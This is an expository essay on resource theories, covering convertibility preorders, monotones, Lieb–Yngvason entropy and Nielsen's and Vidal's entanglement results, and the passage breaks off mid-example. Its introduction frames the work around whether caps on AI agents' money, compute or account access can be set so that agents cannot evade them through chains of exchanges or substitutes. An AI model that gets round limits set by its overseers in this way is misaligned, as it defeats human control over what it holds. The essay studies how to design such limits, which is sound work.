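# Resource theories in physics and category theory, and whether they could define caps for AI agents

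## What a resource theory is

A resource theory is a mathematical account of what an agent can turn into what when it can use some operations freely and no others. Physicists developed the idea first for heat and later for quantum states. *Applied Category Theory* (2018), a post written for an online course, traces the idea's modern general form to two papers from the mid-2010s. It also lists the questions such a theory can be used to answer, which are whether an agent can get what it wants from what it has, what that would cost, how long it would take, and what the ways of doing it are.

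The first of those questions matters to anyone who wants to set a limit, because a limit on one resource means little if its holder can turn something else into that resource. For example, a child whose parents ration sweets but not pocket money can buy more sweets. Whoever sets the limit therefore needs a theory of what converts into what. AI agents are programs that act on someone's behalf and may hold money, computing time or access to accounts. The last sections are about whether anyone can state a limit on such holdings that an agent can't evade through a chain of exchanges.

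### Objects and free operations

In *A mathematical theory of resources*, Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens (2014) place resource theories in what they call the pragmatic tradition of science, which studies how far people can know and control a system rather than how it behaves when left alone. Their oldest example is alchemy, which sought to turn base metals into silver and gold.

A *resource object* is anything that someone can hold and convert, such as a quantum state, a pile of chemicals, a sum of money, or a combination of these. The object need not be worth having, and in *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids*, Fritz (2015) counts waste and pollution as resource objects too. He gives the example of lead, which is useful in batteries but toxic. He therefore derives an object's usefulness from what it can be converted into, alone or together with other objects, instead of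 assigning it a value at the start.

A *free operation* is a process that the theory assumes the agent can use without limit. Combining free operations, one after another or side by side, gives another free operation. The agent can perform other operations only if it already holds a resource that makes them possible. The value of a resource depends on what its holder is able to do. *Quantum Resource Theories* (Chitambar and Gour, 2019) illustrates this with a camper who has a stove and some nonperishable food but no refrigerator. Any ingredient that needs a refrigerator is a resource for the camper, but it would be nothing special in a house with a full refrigerator.

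### The convertibility order

The notation x ≽ y means that free operations can turn x into y. This relation is *reflexive*, meaning that x ≽ x for every object x, because doing nothing is free. It is also *transitive*, meaning that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z, because the agent can carry out one conversion and then the other. A relation with these two properties is called a *preorder*. It records only whether a conversion exists, while the category-theoretic version of the theory also records how to do it.

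Coecke and colleagues illustrate the order with a toy theory of food. A resource object is a pair (a, b), meaning a apples and b bananas, and the only free operation is eating. Then (2,3) ≽ (1,0), because eating one apple and all three bananas turns (2,3) into (1,0). Eating can't turn (1,0) back into (2,3). In general, (a, b) ≽ (a′, b′) exactly when a ≥ a′ and b ≥ b′.

The objects (2,3) and (3,2) are *incomparable*, meaning that neither converts into the other. The first has too few apples to become the second, and the second has too few bananas to become the first. Incomparable objects make the subject nontrivial. Without them, we could rank all objects from most to least useful, which we can't do in most cases of interest.

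In other cases, x ≽ y and y ≽ x both hold. The two objects are then interchangeable within the theory, and Fritz treats them as equal.

In x ≽ y the starting point is on the "greater" side, because whoever has x can also have y. Two bodies of work discussed later use the opposite order. Lieb and Yngvason (1999), in *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, write X ≺ Y, "X precedes Y", when a permitted process leads from X to Y, which is X ≽ Y in the notation used here. Their entropy goes up along permitted processes, so the quantity that free operations cannot raise is minus the entropy. The other is majorization, a standard way of saying that one list of numbers is more uneven than another. Nielsen, in *Conditions for a class of entanglement transformations*, attaches such a list to each entangled quantum state and proves that ψ converts into φ exactly when the list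 of ψ ≺ the list of φ, so the starting point is again on the smaller side.

### Combining objects

Any two objects x and y can be combined into one object, x + y. For food this is ordinary addition: (2,3) + (1,0) = (3,3). Adding the empty object 0, here (0,0), changes nothing. A free resource is an object that an agent can make from 0 by free operations. Eating produces no fruit, so the only free resource for food is (0,0).

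The order must be compatible with combination, meaning that if x ≽ y, then x + z ≽ y + z for every z. This is a mild condition, since the agent can convert x into y and leave z alone. Applying it twice shows that two separate conversions can always be done side by side, because if x ≽ y and w ≽ z, then x + w ≽ y + w ≽ y + z.

The converse of the condition fails in many theories: x + z ≽ y + z can hold even though x alone does not convert into y. The object z is then a catalyst, which makes the conversion possible and is not used up. Nor do x ≽ y and x ≽ z together imply x ≽ y + z. For example, two apples and three bananas can become two apples, or one apple and three bananas, but not both, because that would take three apples.

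### Monotones

Checking every possible sequence of free operations is infeasible in most theories, so people look for numbers that can settle some cases without a full search. A *monotone* is a function M from resource objects to the real numbers such that M(x) ≥ M(y) whenever x ≽ y, so no free operation can raise it. Coecke and colleagues see its main use in showing that conversions are impossible. If M(x) is below M(y), then x cannot be converted into y.

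Some monotones are also *additive*, meaning that M(x + y) = M(x) + M(y). Total price is an example, since the bill for two baskets is the sum of their separate bills. For food, additivity implies that M(a, b) = a·p + b·q, where p is the value of one apple and q the value of one banana. Eating an apple turns (1,0) into (0,0), so (1,0) ≽ (0,0) and p must be at least 0. The same argument applies to q. Any non-negative p and q give an additive monotone, because eating never increases either count and so never increases M.

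Here are three price lists applied to the incomparable pair.

| Price of an apple | Price of a banana | M(2,3) | M(3,2) | Conversion shown to be impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 | (2,3) into (3,2) |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 7 | (3,2) into (2,3) |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | neither |

The first row shows that (2,3) does not convert into (3,2), but it doesn't settle whether the reverse is possible. Although 8 is more than 7, no amount of eating turns three apples and two bananas into two apples and three bananas. Similarly, with both prices at 1, ten apples are worth 10 and one banana is worth 1, yet ten apples do not convert into a banana, because this theory allows eating but not trading. So x cannot convert into y when M(x) < M(y), but M(x) ≥ M(y) does not show that the conversion is possible.

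Several monotones together can decide more conversions than one alone. In the theory of food, the number of apples and the number of bananas are each monotones, given by the price lists (1, 0) and (0, 1). Together they decide every conversion, since x ≽ y holds exactly when x has at least as many apples and at least as many bananas as y.

Additive monotones are convenient because one can value a large holding piece by piece. If x + y ≽ z, then M(x) + M(y) ≥ M(z), so one never has to study the combination x + y itself. But many monotones are not additive. Let M be 1 for any holding with at least two apples and two bananas, and 0 for any other. Eating cannot take a holding from 0 to 1, so M is a monotone. But M(1,1) = 0 and M(2,2) = 1, so two holdings of (1,1) are worth 0 separately and 1 together.

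All of this depends on the list of free operations. Suppose a neighbour will swap one apple for one banana, or the reverse, as often as anyone asks. Now (2,3) ≽ (3,2) and (3,2) ≽ (2,3). The price list in the first row of the table is no longer a monotone, because one free swap can raise the value of a holding from 7 to 8, and the second row fails in the same way. A price list is now a monotone only if apples and bananas have the same price. The total number of pieces of fruit alone determines which conversions are possible, so any two holdings can be compared. Adding free operations can only add conversions, and each added conversion is another condition a monotone has to meet, so a number that gives a bound under one list of operations may give none under a longer list.

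### What counts as free in chemistry

Chemical reactions show the same dependence on free operations in a setting where the choice is a real one. The resource objects are collections of molecules, combination means putting two collections together, and the free operations are whichever reactions one decides to allow. *Lecture 19*, from a course on the mathematics of resources, sets a small puzzle with three reactions:

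- C + O₂ → CO₂
- CO₂ + NaOH → NaHCO₃
- NaHCO₃ + HCl → H₂O + NaCl + CO₂

The listed reactions can turn C + O₂ + NaOH + HCl into CO₂ + H₂O + NaCl. Burning the carbon produces carbon dioxide, which reacts with the sodium hydroxide, and the product then reacts with the hydrochloric acid. Without the second reaction, the conversion would be impossible, because no other reaction on the list uses sodium hydroxide.

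The three reactions do not allow NaOH + HCl to become NaCl + H₂O when no carbon is present. But an acid and a base neutralize each other directly, and Coecke and colleagues use this reaction as an example. Adding it to the list allows the conversion. Two collections that were incomparable under the shorter list are now comparable, although the substances have not changed.

What an agent can get for nothing matters just as much. Take the Haber process, in which N₂ + 3H₂ becomes 2NH₃, the ammonia that goes into fertilizer. If both gases have to be supplied, both are resources. If the theory lets the agent draw nitrogen from the air without limit, then nitrogen is a free resource, 3H₂ ≽ 2NH₃ holds, and hydrogen is the only input left to worry about. (This takes the plant and its energy as free too, which a factory owner would dispute.)

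Chemistry also has quantities that no reaction changes. When CH₄ + 2O₂ becomes CO₂ + 2H₂O, there are four hydrogen atoms before and after. A *conservation law* is a function M for which both M and −M are monotones, so that x ≽ y implies M(x) = M(y). The number of atoms of each element is such a function if nuclear reactions are excluded, as Fritz stipulates. Lieb and Yngvason remark that we can turn hydrogen and oxygen into water but not lead into gold, which is why the alchemists failed.

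If the agent can throw anything away for free, then x ≽ 0 for every x, so a conserved quantity must have the same value on every object as on nothing. The theory of food therefore has no nontrivial conservation law. Similarly, if a chemist can pour things down the drain for free, atom counts are no longer conserved, because they can fall. They still cannot rise, so they remain useful as ordinary monotones, a weaker constraint than conservation.

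Without free disposal, a resource can have negative value. Nuclear waste is the usual example, since getting rid of it uses up other resources. The argument that an apple can't have a negative price relied on being able to eat the apple, so it doesn't apply to nuclear waste.

The order classifies every conversion as either possible or impossible, even when a reaction runs too slowly to be useful or yields nearly but not exactly what one wanted. Fritz acknowledges that this requires a sharp choice about which reactions to include, and he suggests including those that the available equipment can carry out. He leaves approximate conversion, and quantities such as the speed of a reaction, to later work.

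### Converting x and using x in place of y

So far x ≽ y has meant that x turns into y and is gone afterwards. Fritz points out that it can also mean "x can substitute for y". In his example, Alice can do Bob's job at a company when Bob is away, but Bob cannot do Alice's. Under this reading, the objects stay as they are and only their use changes.

The mathematics is the same for both readings, so every result about conversion also holds for substitution. Substitution is reflexive because Alice can stand in for herself, and transitive because if Alice can stand in for Bob and Bob for Charlie, then Alice can stand in for Charlie. Fritz adds that she may not be able to cover for both at once, which is the point made above about x ≽ y and x ≽ z. He also mentions other readings, including "I prefer x to y" and "there is a market on which I can exchange x for y".

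The two readings are also connected, because convertibility implies a kind of substitutability. Chitambar and Gour observe that if free operations can convert one state into another, the first is good for every task the second is good for, since one can always convert it first. Substitutability does not imply convertibility, since Alice can do Bob's work even if no process could turn her into Bob.

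There are therefore two ways around a limit on a resource. A person forbidden to own a hammer may trade something for one, or may drive the nail with a stone. In the second case the person never has a hammer, so an inventory taken at any time would show no violation. A monotone can reflect this possibility only if whoever defined the order had already included the stone as something that can do a hammer's job.

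## Thermodynamics as the first theory of convertibility, 1824 to 1999

In 1824 the French military engineer Sadi Carnot published a short book about steam engines, which then wasted most of the heat from their fuel. He wanted to know how much *work*, meaning energy in a form that can lift a weight, can be obtained from two bodies at different temperatures. In *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids*, Fritz reads this as a question about which resources convert into which, and he counts Carnot's book as the start of such thinking in thermodynamics.

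A heat engine takes heat from a hot body, turns part of it into work and releases the rest into a cold body. In modern notation, the fraction that becomes work is at most 1 − Tc/Th, where Th and Tc are the temperatures of the hot and cold bodies in kelvins. With the hot body at 500 K and the cold one at 300 K, the bound is 1 − 300/500 = 0.4, so an engine of any design that takes in 1000 joules of heat delivers at most 400 joules of work.

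The reason is an argument about chaining conversions. An ideal engine that reaches the bound can also run backwards, using 400 joules of work to draw 600 joules of heat from the cold body and deliver 1000 to the hot one. Now suppose that a better engine could get 450 joules of work from 1000 joules of heat, releasing only 550 into the cold body. Its owner could spend 400 of the 450 on running the ideal engine backwards. The hot body would be as it was before, the cold body would have lost 50 joules, and 50 joules of work would be left over. Cooling a single body and getting work from it, with no other effect, is exactly what Lord Kelvin's version of the second law of thermodynamics forbids. (Carnot relied on an older theory of heat, but he too combined one engine with another running in reverse.)

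In the 1850s and 1860s the German physicist Rudolf Clausius found a quantity that makes the imaginary second engine unnecessary. When a body at temperature T takes in a small amount of heat Q reversibly, its *entropy* rises by Q/T. The total entropy of everything involved can't fall. In the example, the hot body loses 1000/500 = 2 joules per kelvin of entropy. Work carries no entropy, so the cold body must gain at least 2 joules per kelvin, which at 300 K takes at least 600 joules of heat. That leaves at most 400 joules for work.

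Used this way, entropy only rules out conversions. A complete theory must also establish that a process exists for every conversion that would not lower the total entropy. Proving this requires assumptions that Carnot and Clausius did not state explicitly.

### Adiabatic accessibility

In 1909 the mathematician Constantin Carathéodory proposed to build thermodynamics on which states a system can reach from which others, without taking heat as a basic notion. He postulated that close to every state there are others that no *adiabatic* process, meaning one inside an insulating enclosure, can reach from it. *Ambiguities in order-theoretic formulations of thermodynamics* (Marsland, Brown and Valente, 2014) compares this reachability relation to the relation in relativity between events that can influence one another. His method relied on calculus and yielded an entropy only locally, for states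 near one another.

Robin Giles went further in a 1964 book, which Lieb and Yngvason call the work closest to their own. He paired a change that is impossible by itself with a possible one, so that the two could happen together. Heat doesn't flow by itself from a cold kitchen shelf to a warm room, for instance, but a refrigerator can move it there while causing some other change. Giles measured the entropy of a change by counting how many runs of one standard process would offset it.

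The 1999 paper by Lieb and Yngvason has the same starting point. A state Y is *adiabatically accessible* from a state X, written X ≽ Y, if someone can change X into Y using any equipment and a weight. The equipment must end up exactly as it began, and the weight may change only in height. X and Y are equilibrium states, meaning that the system has settled down, but anything may happen in between, including a bomb exploding in a closed container or someone smashing the system with a hammer and reassembling it.

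In resource terms, work is free here because the weight may end up lower than it started. Warming an object is also free, since rubbing does it. Cooling an object with no other lasting effect is impossible, so a cold object is worth having. The equipment is a catalyst because it comes back unchanged.

In *The Mathematical Structure of the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2002), Lieb and Yngvason stress that their theorems hold for any relation that satisfies the assumptions, even one without this physical definition. This is why the theorems matter outside physics.

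### The axioms and the comparison hypothesis

Let X + Y stand for two systems side by side, and tX for a fraction t of a system, such as half of a kilogram of water in the same condition as the whole. Lieb and Yngvason place six basic axioms on the order. By three of them, the order is reflexive and transitive, and two separate conversions can take place side by side, all of which the previous section assumed for every resource theory. The other three concern amounts:

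- Scaling: if X ≽ Y, then tX ≽ tY for every positive t.
- Splitting and recombination: anyone can divide X into tX and (1 − t)X, and put the two back together, for free.
- Stability: if X + εZ ≽ Y + εW for some Z and W and for arbitrarily small amounts ε, then X ≽ Y. In other words, a speck of something else can't make the difference between possible and impossible.

Together these axioms imply that a catalyst never makes possible a conversion that was impossible without it. Suppose that X + Z ≽ Y + Z, and that X is divided into a thousand equal parts. By scaling, a thousandth of Z is enough to convert one part of X into a thousandth of Y. That piece of Z comes back unchanged, so it can convert the remaining parts one after another until all of X has become Y. The same argument works for arbitrarily small pieces of Z, so by stability X ≽ Y holds without any Z.

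Real systems satisfy these axioms only within limits. Two suns don't combine into one larger sun with the same properties, because gravity changes the result, and a single molecule can't be halved. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) identifies another exception in systems whose parts are strongly correlated, for which the usual statistical entropy may have the required properties only in the limit of large size.

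The construction below also requires the *comparison hypothesis* that, for any two states X and Y of the same system (the same amounts of the same substances), X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. This must also hold for states of a divided system, where one portion is in one condition and the rest in another. The theory of food from the previous section violates the hypothesis because some holdings of fruit are incomparable.

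### Building the entropy

The construction measures a state against mixtures of two reference states. For example, the system could be a kilogram of copper, whose energy we assume for simplicity is proportional to its temperature. The reference states are X₀, at 200 K, and X₁, at 800 K, and the state whose entropy we want is X, at 400 K. Rubbing the copper turns X₀ into X₁, but no adiabatic process turns X₁ back into X₀.

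Now consider (1 − λ)X₀ + λX₁, that is, 1 − λ kilograms at 200 K next to λ kilograms at 800 K, with the two pieces kept apart. If λ = 0, all the copper is at 200 K and rubbing turns it into X. If λ = 1, all of it is at 800 K, and it can't become X. Somewhere in between, the conversion stops being possible, and that point is the entropy:

S(X) = sup{λ : (1 − λ)X₀ + λX₁ ≽ X}.

The supremum is the largest such λ, or the value they approach if there is no largest. For any λ above S(X), the mixture doesn't convert into X, so by the comparison hypothesis X must convert into the mixture. By stability, each converts into the other at λ = S(X). The entropy of a state is therefore the share of X₁ in the mixture that is interchangeable with it.

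For the copper at 400 K, this share is one half. If half a kilogram starts at 200 K and the other half at 800 K, an ideal engine can run between them until both reach √(200 × 800) = 400 K, using the energy that leaves the copper to lift the weight. Lowering the weight can drive the engine in reverse and restore the original temperatures, so S(X) = 1/2. If the two pieces touch without an engine between them, they end up at 500 K. On the same scale, S(T) = log(T/200)/log 4, which is about 0.66 at 500 K. No adiabatic process can reverse this increase in entropy from 0.5 to 0.66.

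The main theorem is that if the six axioms hold, and the comparison hypothesis holds for every way of dividing the system, then X ≽ Y exactly when S(X) ≤ S(Y). For divided systems with the same total amount of material, the same rule applies to the sum of the portions' entropies, each multiplied by the portion's size. Any other function that determines all of these conversions in this way has the form aS + b with a > 0, so the entropy is unique apart from the choice of unit and zero point. Conversely, if such a function exists, then the axioms and the comparison hypothesis hold.

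Given this construction, the proof replaces every portion on both sides with the mixture of X₀ and X₁ that is interchangeable with it. Both sides then consist only of X₀ and X₁, and the side with less X₁ can become the other, because X₀ converts into X₁ but not the reverse.

A further theorem puts the entropies of different systems on a common scale, so that the entropy of a combined system is the sum of the entropies of its parts. One body's entropy can then fall as long as another's rises by at least as much. This condition determines which joint conversions are possible, regardless of the machine that connects the two bodies. Lieb and Yngvason remark that if additivity failed, each new design of steam engine would need its own steam tables, which list the properties of steam.

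The theorem does not determine which way physical processes run. Marsland and colleagues point out that −S represents the same order with the inequality reversed, and that the theorem does not identify which of the two functions is the physical entropy. Carathéodory had met a similar ambiguity and thought a single experiment would settle it. Marsland and colleagues argue that Lieb and Yngvason also settle it, with an additional assumption they introduce later. This matters little for a theory of conversion, because the order is given at the start.

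### The parallel with utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already proved a theorem of almost the same form in economics in the 1940s. It concerns an agent who has preferences among outcomes and lotteries over them. If the agent can compare any two options, and the preferences meet a few other conditions, a utility function represents them and is unique apart from its unit and zero point. To construct it, the worst outcome is given utility 0 and the best utility 1. If the agent is indifferent between a week's holiday and a lottery with a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst, the holiday has utility 0.3. The lottery corresponds to the two pieces of copper, with probabilities in place of amounts.

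Fritz suggests in *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* that the entropy theorem may follow from the utility theorem, but he does not derive it. He also proves a version for resource theories in general, discussed in a later section. All of these theorems require total comparability. If a single number decides every conversion, any two objects must be comparable, because any two numbers are.

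### What the comparison hypothesis contributes

Jos Uffink, a philosopher of physics, called the theorem "true progress in the formulation of the second law" in *Bluff your way in the second law of thermodynamics* (2001). He noted that anyone who finds the comparison hypothesis physically plausible gets the entropy principle without Carathéodory's postulate. But the hypothesis is much less obvious than the six axioms. Giles had assumed that whenever two states can both become a third, one of them can become the other. Lieb and Yngvason test this with ice and with cold hydrogen and oxygen gas. Both can become hot water, so by Giles's assumption either the gases can become ice or the ice can become the gases. That may be true, because people know how to split water into its elements, but it would be strange for a law of nature to depend on the invention of a particular technique.

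They therefore derive the hypothesis from assumptions about *simple systems*, which have one energy coordinate and one or more mechanical ones such as volume. Most of these assumptions are about pressure, mixing and thermal contact. A crucial one, called transversality, requires that for every state there are two states in thermal equilibrium with each other, one with lower entropy than the given state and one with higher. A gas meets this requirement because it can be at one temperature in a small volume or a large one, and its entropy is higher in the large one. (Once chemical reactions and mixing come in, their basic assumptions prove only that X ≽ Y implies S(X) ≤ S(Y). The converse then rests on a further fact about nature, which experiments can check.)

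To find out what happens without transversality, Lieb and Yngvason imagine a world that contains only thermometers, meaning bodies whose energy alone fixes their state. The copper in the example is such a body, but it needed an engine with a gas or something similar inside. This world has no such engine, so the only operations left are rubbing and thermal contact.

In that world a half kilogram at 200 K and a half kilogram at 800 K are incomparable with a kilogram at 400 K. The two pieces can't become the kilogram because they hold more energy, and neither operation removes energy. The kilogram can't become the two pieces because neither operation makes anything colder than the coldest piece present. The construction now gives two numbers instead of one. The mixture converts into the kilogram only for λ up to 1/3, and the kilogram converts into the mixture only at λ = 1. Between these values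 neither converts into the other. Total energy and lowest temperature can each rule out conversions, as the counts of apples and bananas did, but neither decides all of them. Supplying a gas and letting people run engines makes the states comparable again, much as the neighbour who swaps apples for bananas made fruit comparable.

Outside equilibrium, comparability is even harder to justify. In *The entropy concept for non-equilibrium states*, Lieb and Yngvason (2013) define two entropies for a non-equilibrium state X. S₋(X) is the highest entropy of any equilibrium state that can become X, and S₊(X) is the lowest entropy of any equilibrium state that X can become. Their example is two pieces of copper joined by a thin layer that conducts heat slowly, again with only rubbing and conduction allowed. The state with the pieces at 200 K and 800 K can be made from copper at 200 K throughout, by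 rubbing one piece, but not from uniformly warmer copper. Left alone, it settles at 500 K. On the scale used above, S₋ is therefore 0 and S₊ is about 0.66.

Neither number can fall in an adiabatic process, so a conversion that would lower either one is impossible. If S₊(X) ≤ S₋(Y), the conversion from X to Y is possible. In the remaining cases, the two numbers don't determine whether the conversion is possible. Any function that agrees with the ordinary entropy in equilibrium and never falls in an adiabatic process must lie between them. If someone can take the copper apart and run an ideal engine between the halves, S₋ and S₊ both equal 0.5. If the halves are permanently joined, heat leaks through the layer while the engine runs, and S₋ remains below S₊.

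Lieb and Yngvason prove that S₋ and S₊ coincide for all states exactly when all states are comparable, which holds exactly when every non-equilibrium state is interchangeable with some equilibrium state. They find it implausible that a state with a strong flow of heat through it is interchangeable with an equilibrium state, because one could then switch the flow on and off reversibly, but they have no rigorous proof. An engineering textbook by Elias Gyftopoulos and Gian Paolo Beretta instead assumes that all states are comparable and defines entropy by the most work that a system can yield together with a large heat reservoir. Lieb and Yngvason reply that without comparability the result may depend on the choice of reservoir. Their own two entropies don't depend on that choice, but they give only a range for the work. With a reservoir at temperature T₀, the range is T₀(S₊ − S₋) wide, in ordinary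 units. For very small quantum systems, physicists have gone from two such quantities to a family of second laws, which the section on catalysts describes.

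## Entanglement as a resource and the failure of a single measure, 1995 to 2000

Thermodynamics needs only one number because its equilibrium states are comparable. In the mid-1990s the physicist Charles Bennett and his colleagues began to study conversions of a different resource, quantum *entanglement*, and by 1999 there was an exact rule for converting the simplest kind. Under that rule, some entangled states are not comparable, even in systems with only three levels.

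### What entanglement is

A quantum system with two levels, 0 and 1, can be in a *superposition* of both. Each level then has an amplitude, whose square is the probability that a measurement finds the system at that level. For two such systems, |00⟩ means both are at level 0 and |11⟩ means both are at level 1. In the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, a measurement finds both systems at 0 half the time and both at 1 the other half, so the two results always agree even though nobody can predict either one.

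Someone could produce the same agreement without entanglement by tossing a coin and setting both systems to 0 or both to 1 accordingly. Other measurements can tell the two cases apart, such as one that distinguishes (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 from (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Measuring both systems this way gives matching results every time for the entangled pair, but only half the time for the pair set by a coin toss.

The entangled pair is in a *pure* state, which means that the state describes the pair completely. Yet each half by itself is as random as a coin toss. The review *Quantum entanglement* connects this with Erwin Schrödinger's approach, in which a pure state is more entangled the more random its halves are.

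### Distant laboratories and a telephone

Entanglement becomes a resource when its holders can't make it for themselves. If Alice and Bob work in distant laboratories, each can do anything to the systems in their own laboratory, and they can talk by telephone, but they can't send each other quantum systems. Physicists call the operations still open to them *local operations and classical communication*, or LOCC. The textbook *Principles of Quantum Communication Theory* (2020) defines an LOCC operation as a finite chain of steps, of any length, in which one party acts locally and sends the other a message. Chitambar and Gour justify the restriction on practical grounds, because ordinary messages are easy to send and quantum systems are hard to send intact.

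With these operations Alice can toss a coin, phone Bob with the result, and prepare a system while he prepares a matching one. The states they can make this way, called *separable*, are the free resources of the theory, and all other states are entangled.

These definitions are simple to state but hard to apply. Deciding whether a given state is separable is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. As of their 2019 review, Chitambar and Gour knew of no method at all for deciding whether a given operation is LOCC. Alice and Bob can approximate some operations ever more closely with more rounds of phone calls but can never perform them exactly.

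### What teleportation uses up

Suppose that Alice has a two-level system, or *qubit*, in a state unknown to her, and wants Bob to have that state. She can't find out what it is and describe it by phone, because a measurement disturbs the qubit and reveals only a little about it. If she and Bob share an entangled pair, she can instead measure the qubit jointly with her half of the pair. This measurement has four possible outcomes, so telling Bob which one occurred takes two bits. He then performs the operation that corresponds to that outcome, and his half of the pair takes on the state that Alice's qubit had. The procedure, called *teleportation*, uses up the pair. Chitambar and Gour write it as an inequality between resources:

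one entangled pair + two classical bits ≽ one qubit sent.

Under LOCC the two bits are free, so the pair is the only resource used up. The conversion can't be reversed, because sending one qubit can't produce both an entangled pair and two classical bits. Another procedure, *superdense coding*, turns one pair and one sent qubit into two classical bits. If Alice and Bob had unlimited entangled pairs, the two procedures together would make one sent qubit interchangeable with two classical bits.

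### Nielsen's theorem

With suitable choices of levels on each side, one can write any pure state of two systems in the form

√λ₁|11⟩ + √λ₂|22⟩ + … + √λ_d|dd⟩,

where the λs are non-negative and add up to 1. The square roots are the state's *Schmidt coefficients*. Their squares, the λs, are the probabilities that Alice and Bob both find level 1, both find level 2, and so on. Two states with the same list of λs are interchangeable, because Alice and Bob can change the levels locally and reversibly. Conversion therefore depends only on the lists. An unentangled state of two three-level systems has the list (1, 0, 0), and the most entangled state has (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

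To compare two lists x and y, arrange each from its largest entry to its smallest. Then y *majorizes* x, written x ≺ y, if

x₁ + … + x_k ≤ y₁ + … + y_k for every k from 1 to d, with equality at k = d.

For example, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) ≺ (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), because 1/3 ≤ 0.5 and 2/3 ≤ 0.75. If the entries are shares of a total income, x ≺ y means that, for every k, the k richest people together have no more of the income under x than under y. Equivalently, one can get from y to x by averaging pairs of entries, fully or partly, as when a rich person gives some money to a poorer one.

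Nielsen proved in 1999 that ψ ≽ φ exactly when λ_ψ ≺ λ_φ. Free operations can thus make a list more uneven, but never more even. *Thermodynamics of bipartite entanglement* (2016) notes that the state whose list has d equal entries can therefore become any state whose list has d entries.

For example, to turn (0.5, 0.5) into (0.8, 0.2), Alice makes a measurement that has two equally likely outcomes and only partly distinguishes her levels. One outcome leaves the pair in the desired state, √0.8|00⟩ + √0.2|11⟩. The other leaves it in √0.2|00⟩ + √0.8|11⟩, so she tells Bob, and they both swap levels 0 and 1. Nielsen's proof builds every permitted conversion from at most d − 1 such steps, one for each averaging of two entries, and each step takes one bit of communication.

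The proof that all other conversions are impossible begins with a result by Hoi-Kwong Lo and Sandu Popescu. Whatever Alice and Bob can achieve in many rounds, they can also achieve with one measurement by Alice, one message, and one operation by Bob. Suppose that such a procedure turns ψ into φ. After Alice's measurement but before her call, Bob's system already has the list of φ, though its levels may be rotated in a way that depends on her outcome. Averaged over the outcomes, his system must look just as it did before she measured, or she could signal to him instantly. So Bob's half of ψ is an average of rotated copies of his half of φ. Such averaging can only make a list more even, which gives λ_ψ ≺ λ_φ. (Nielsen gets the same kind of average by algebra, for Alice's half.)

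### Two states that entropy ranks and no operation connects

Let ψ have the list (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and let φ have the list (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

| Entries added | ψ | φ |
|---|---|---|
| The largest | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The two largest | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

The states ψ and φ are incomparable. The relation ψ ≽ φ requires every sum in the ψ column to be at most the sum beside it, but 0.5 is more than 0.4. The relation φ ≽ ψ requires the reverse, but 0.8 is more than 0.75.

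But both can become the state with the list (0.5, 0.5, 0), the standard entangled pair used in teleportation. Entanglement therefore violates Giles's assumption in thermodynamics that if two states can both become a third, at least one of them can become the other.

The usual single measure is the *entropy of entanglement*, −(λ₁ log₂ λ₁ + … + λ_d log₂ λ_d), which is higher for more even lists. It is 1.5 bits for ψ and about 1.52 bits for φ. Because entropy is a monotone, these values rule out turning ψ into φ, but they don't show that turning φ into ψ is also impossible.

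The failure can't occur with two-level systems. Their lists have the form (λ, 1 − λ), so any two states are comparable, and entropy determines which conversions are possible. Nielsen conjectured that almost all pairs of randomly chosen states are incomparable when both systems are large. He argued heuristically that the difference between the partial sums of two random lists goes up and down much like a random walk as more terms are added. The states are comparable only if the difference never changes sign.

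### Vidal's monotones

If one number isn't enough, how many are? Vidal, in *Entanglement of pure states for a single copy*, uses the sums of the smallest entries,

E_k(ψ) = λ_k + λ_{k+1} + … + λ_d.

Since each list adds up to 1, E_k is 1 minus the sum of the k − 1 largest entries. By Nielsen's theorem, ψ ≽ φ exactly when E_k(ψ) ≥ E_k(φ) for every k from 2 to d. These d − 1 numbers are a complete family of monotones, and Vidal describes them as a minimal set. For the two states above, (E₂, E₃) is (0.5, 0.25) for ψ and (0.6, 0.2) for φ. Since φ has the larger E₂ and ψ has the larger E₃, neither ψ ≽ φ nor φ ≽ ψ holds.

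The same numbers determine the probability of success when a conversion isn't certain. The greatest probability of turning ψ into φ is the smallest of the ratios E_k(ψ)/E_k(φ), or 1 if none is below 1. Here that is 0.5/0.6 = 5/6 for turning ψ into φ, and 0.2/0.25 = 4/5 for the reverse.

To turn ψ into φ with these odds, Alice and Bob first convert ψ with certainty into a state with the list (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Alice then makes a measurement that, if it succeeds, shrinks the first entry to 1/3 and leaves the others unchanged. The entries then sum to 5/6, which is the probability of success, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). If the measurement fails, the list is (1, 0, 0) and all the entanglement is gone.

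Because of such gambles, Vidal's *Entanglement monotones* (2000) defines an *entanglement monotone* as a quantity that LOCC can't increase on average, though it can increase in a particular run. In the gamble above, entropy rises from 1.5 to 1.52 bits with probability 5/6 and falls to 0 otherwise, for an average of about 1.27. Someone willing to risk losing everything can therefore exceed a limit on the average if they are lucky. Some quantities can't increase in any run. One is the number of nonzero entries in the list, so LOCC can never turn a standard pair, which has two, into a state with three.

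Vidal also shows how to construct every entanglement monotone for pure states. Each is a function of the state of one half that depends only on the list and is *concave*, meaning that its value for an average of two states is at least the average of its values for those states. There are infinitely many such functions, including entropy, and some can be far more informative than others about a given conversion. Vidal gives the example of two states with the lists (0.5000, 0.4991, 0.0009) and (0.7000, 0.2737, 0.0263), which both have an entropy of 1.0099 bits. If entropy were the only constraint, the first could be converted into the second with certainty. A related measure limits the probability to about 88%. By the formula above, the probability is only about 3%, because the smallest entry would have to grow from 0.0009 to 0.0263.

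It might seem that the odds themselves could restore a complete ranking, with ψ more entangled than φ if turning ψ into φ is likelier to succeed than the reverse. By that rule ψ ranks above φ in the earlier example, though its entropy is lower. But the rule can also run in a circle. Vidal gives three states with these lists, each divided by 144:

- A: (108, 12, 12, 12)
- B: (66, 66, 6, 6)
- C: (47, 47, 47, 3)

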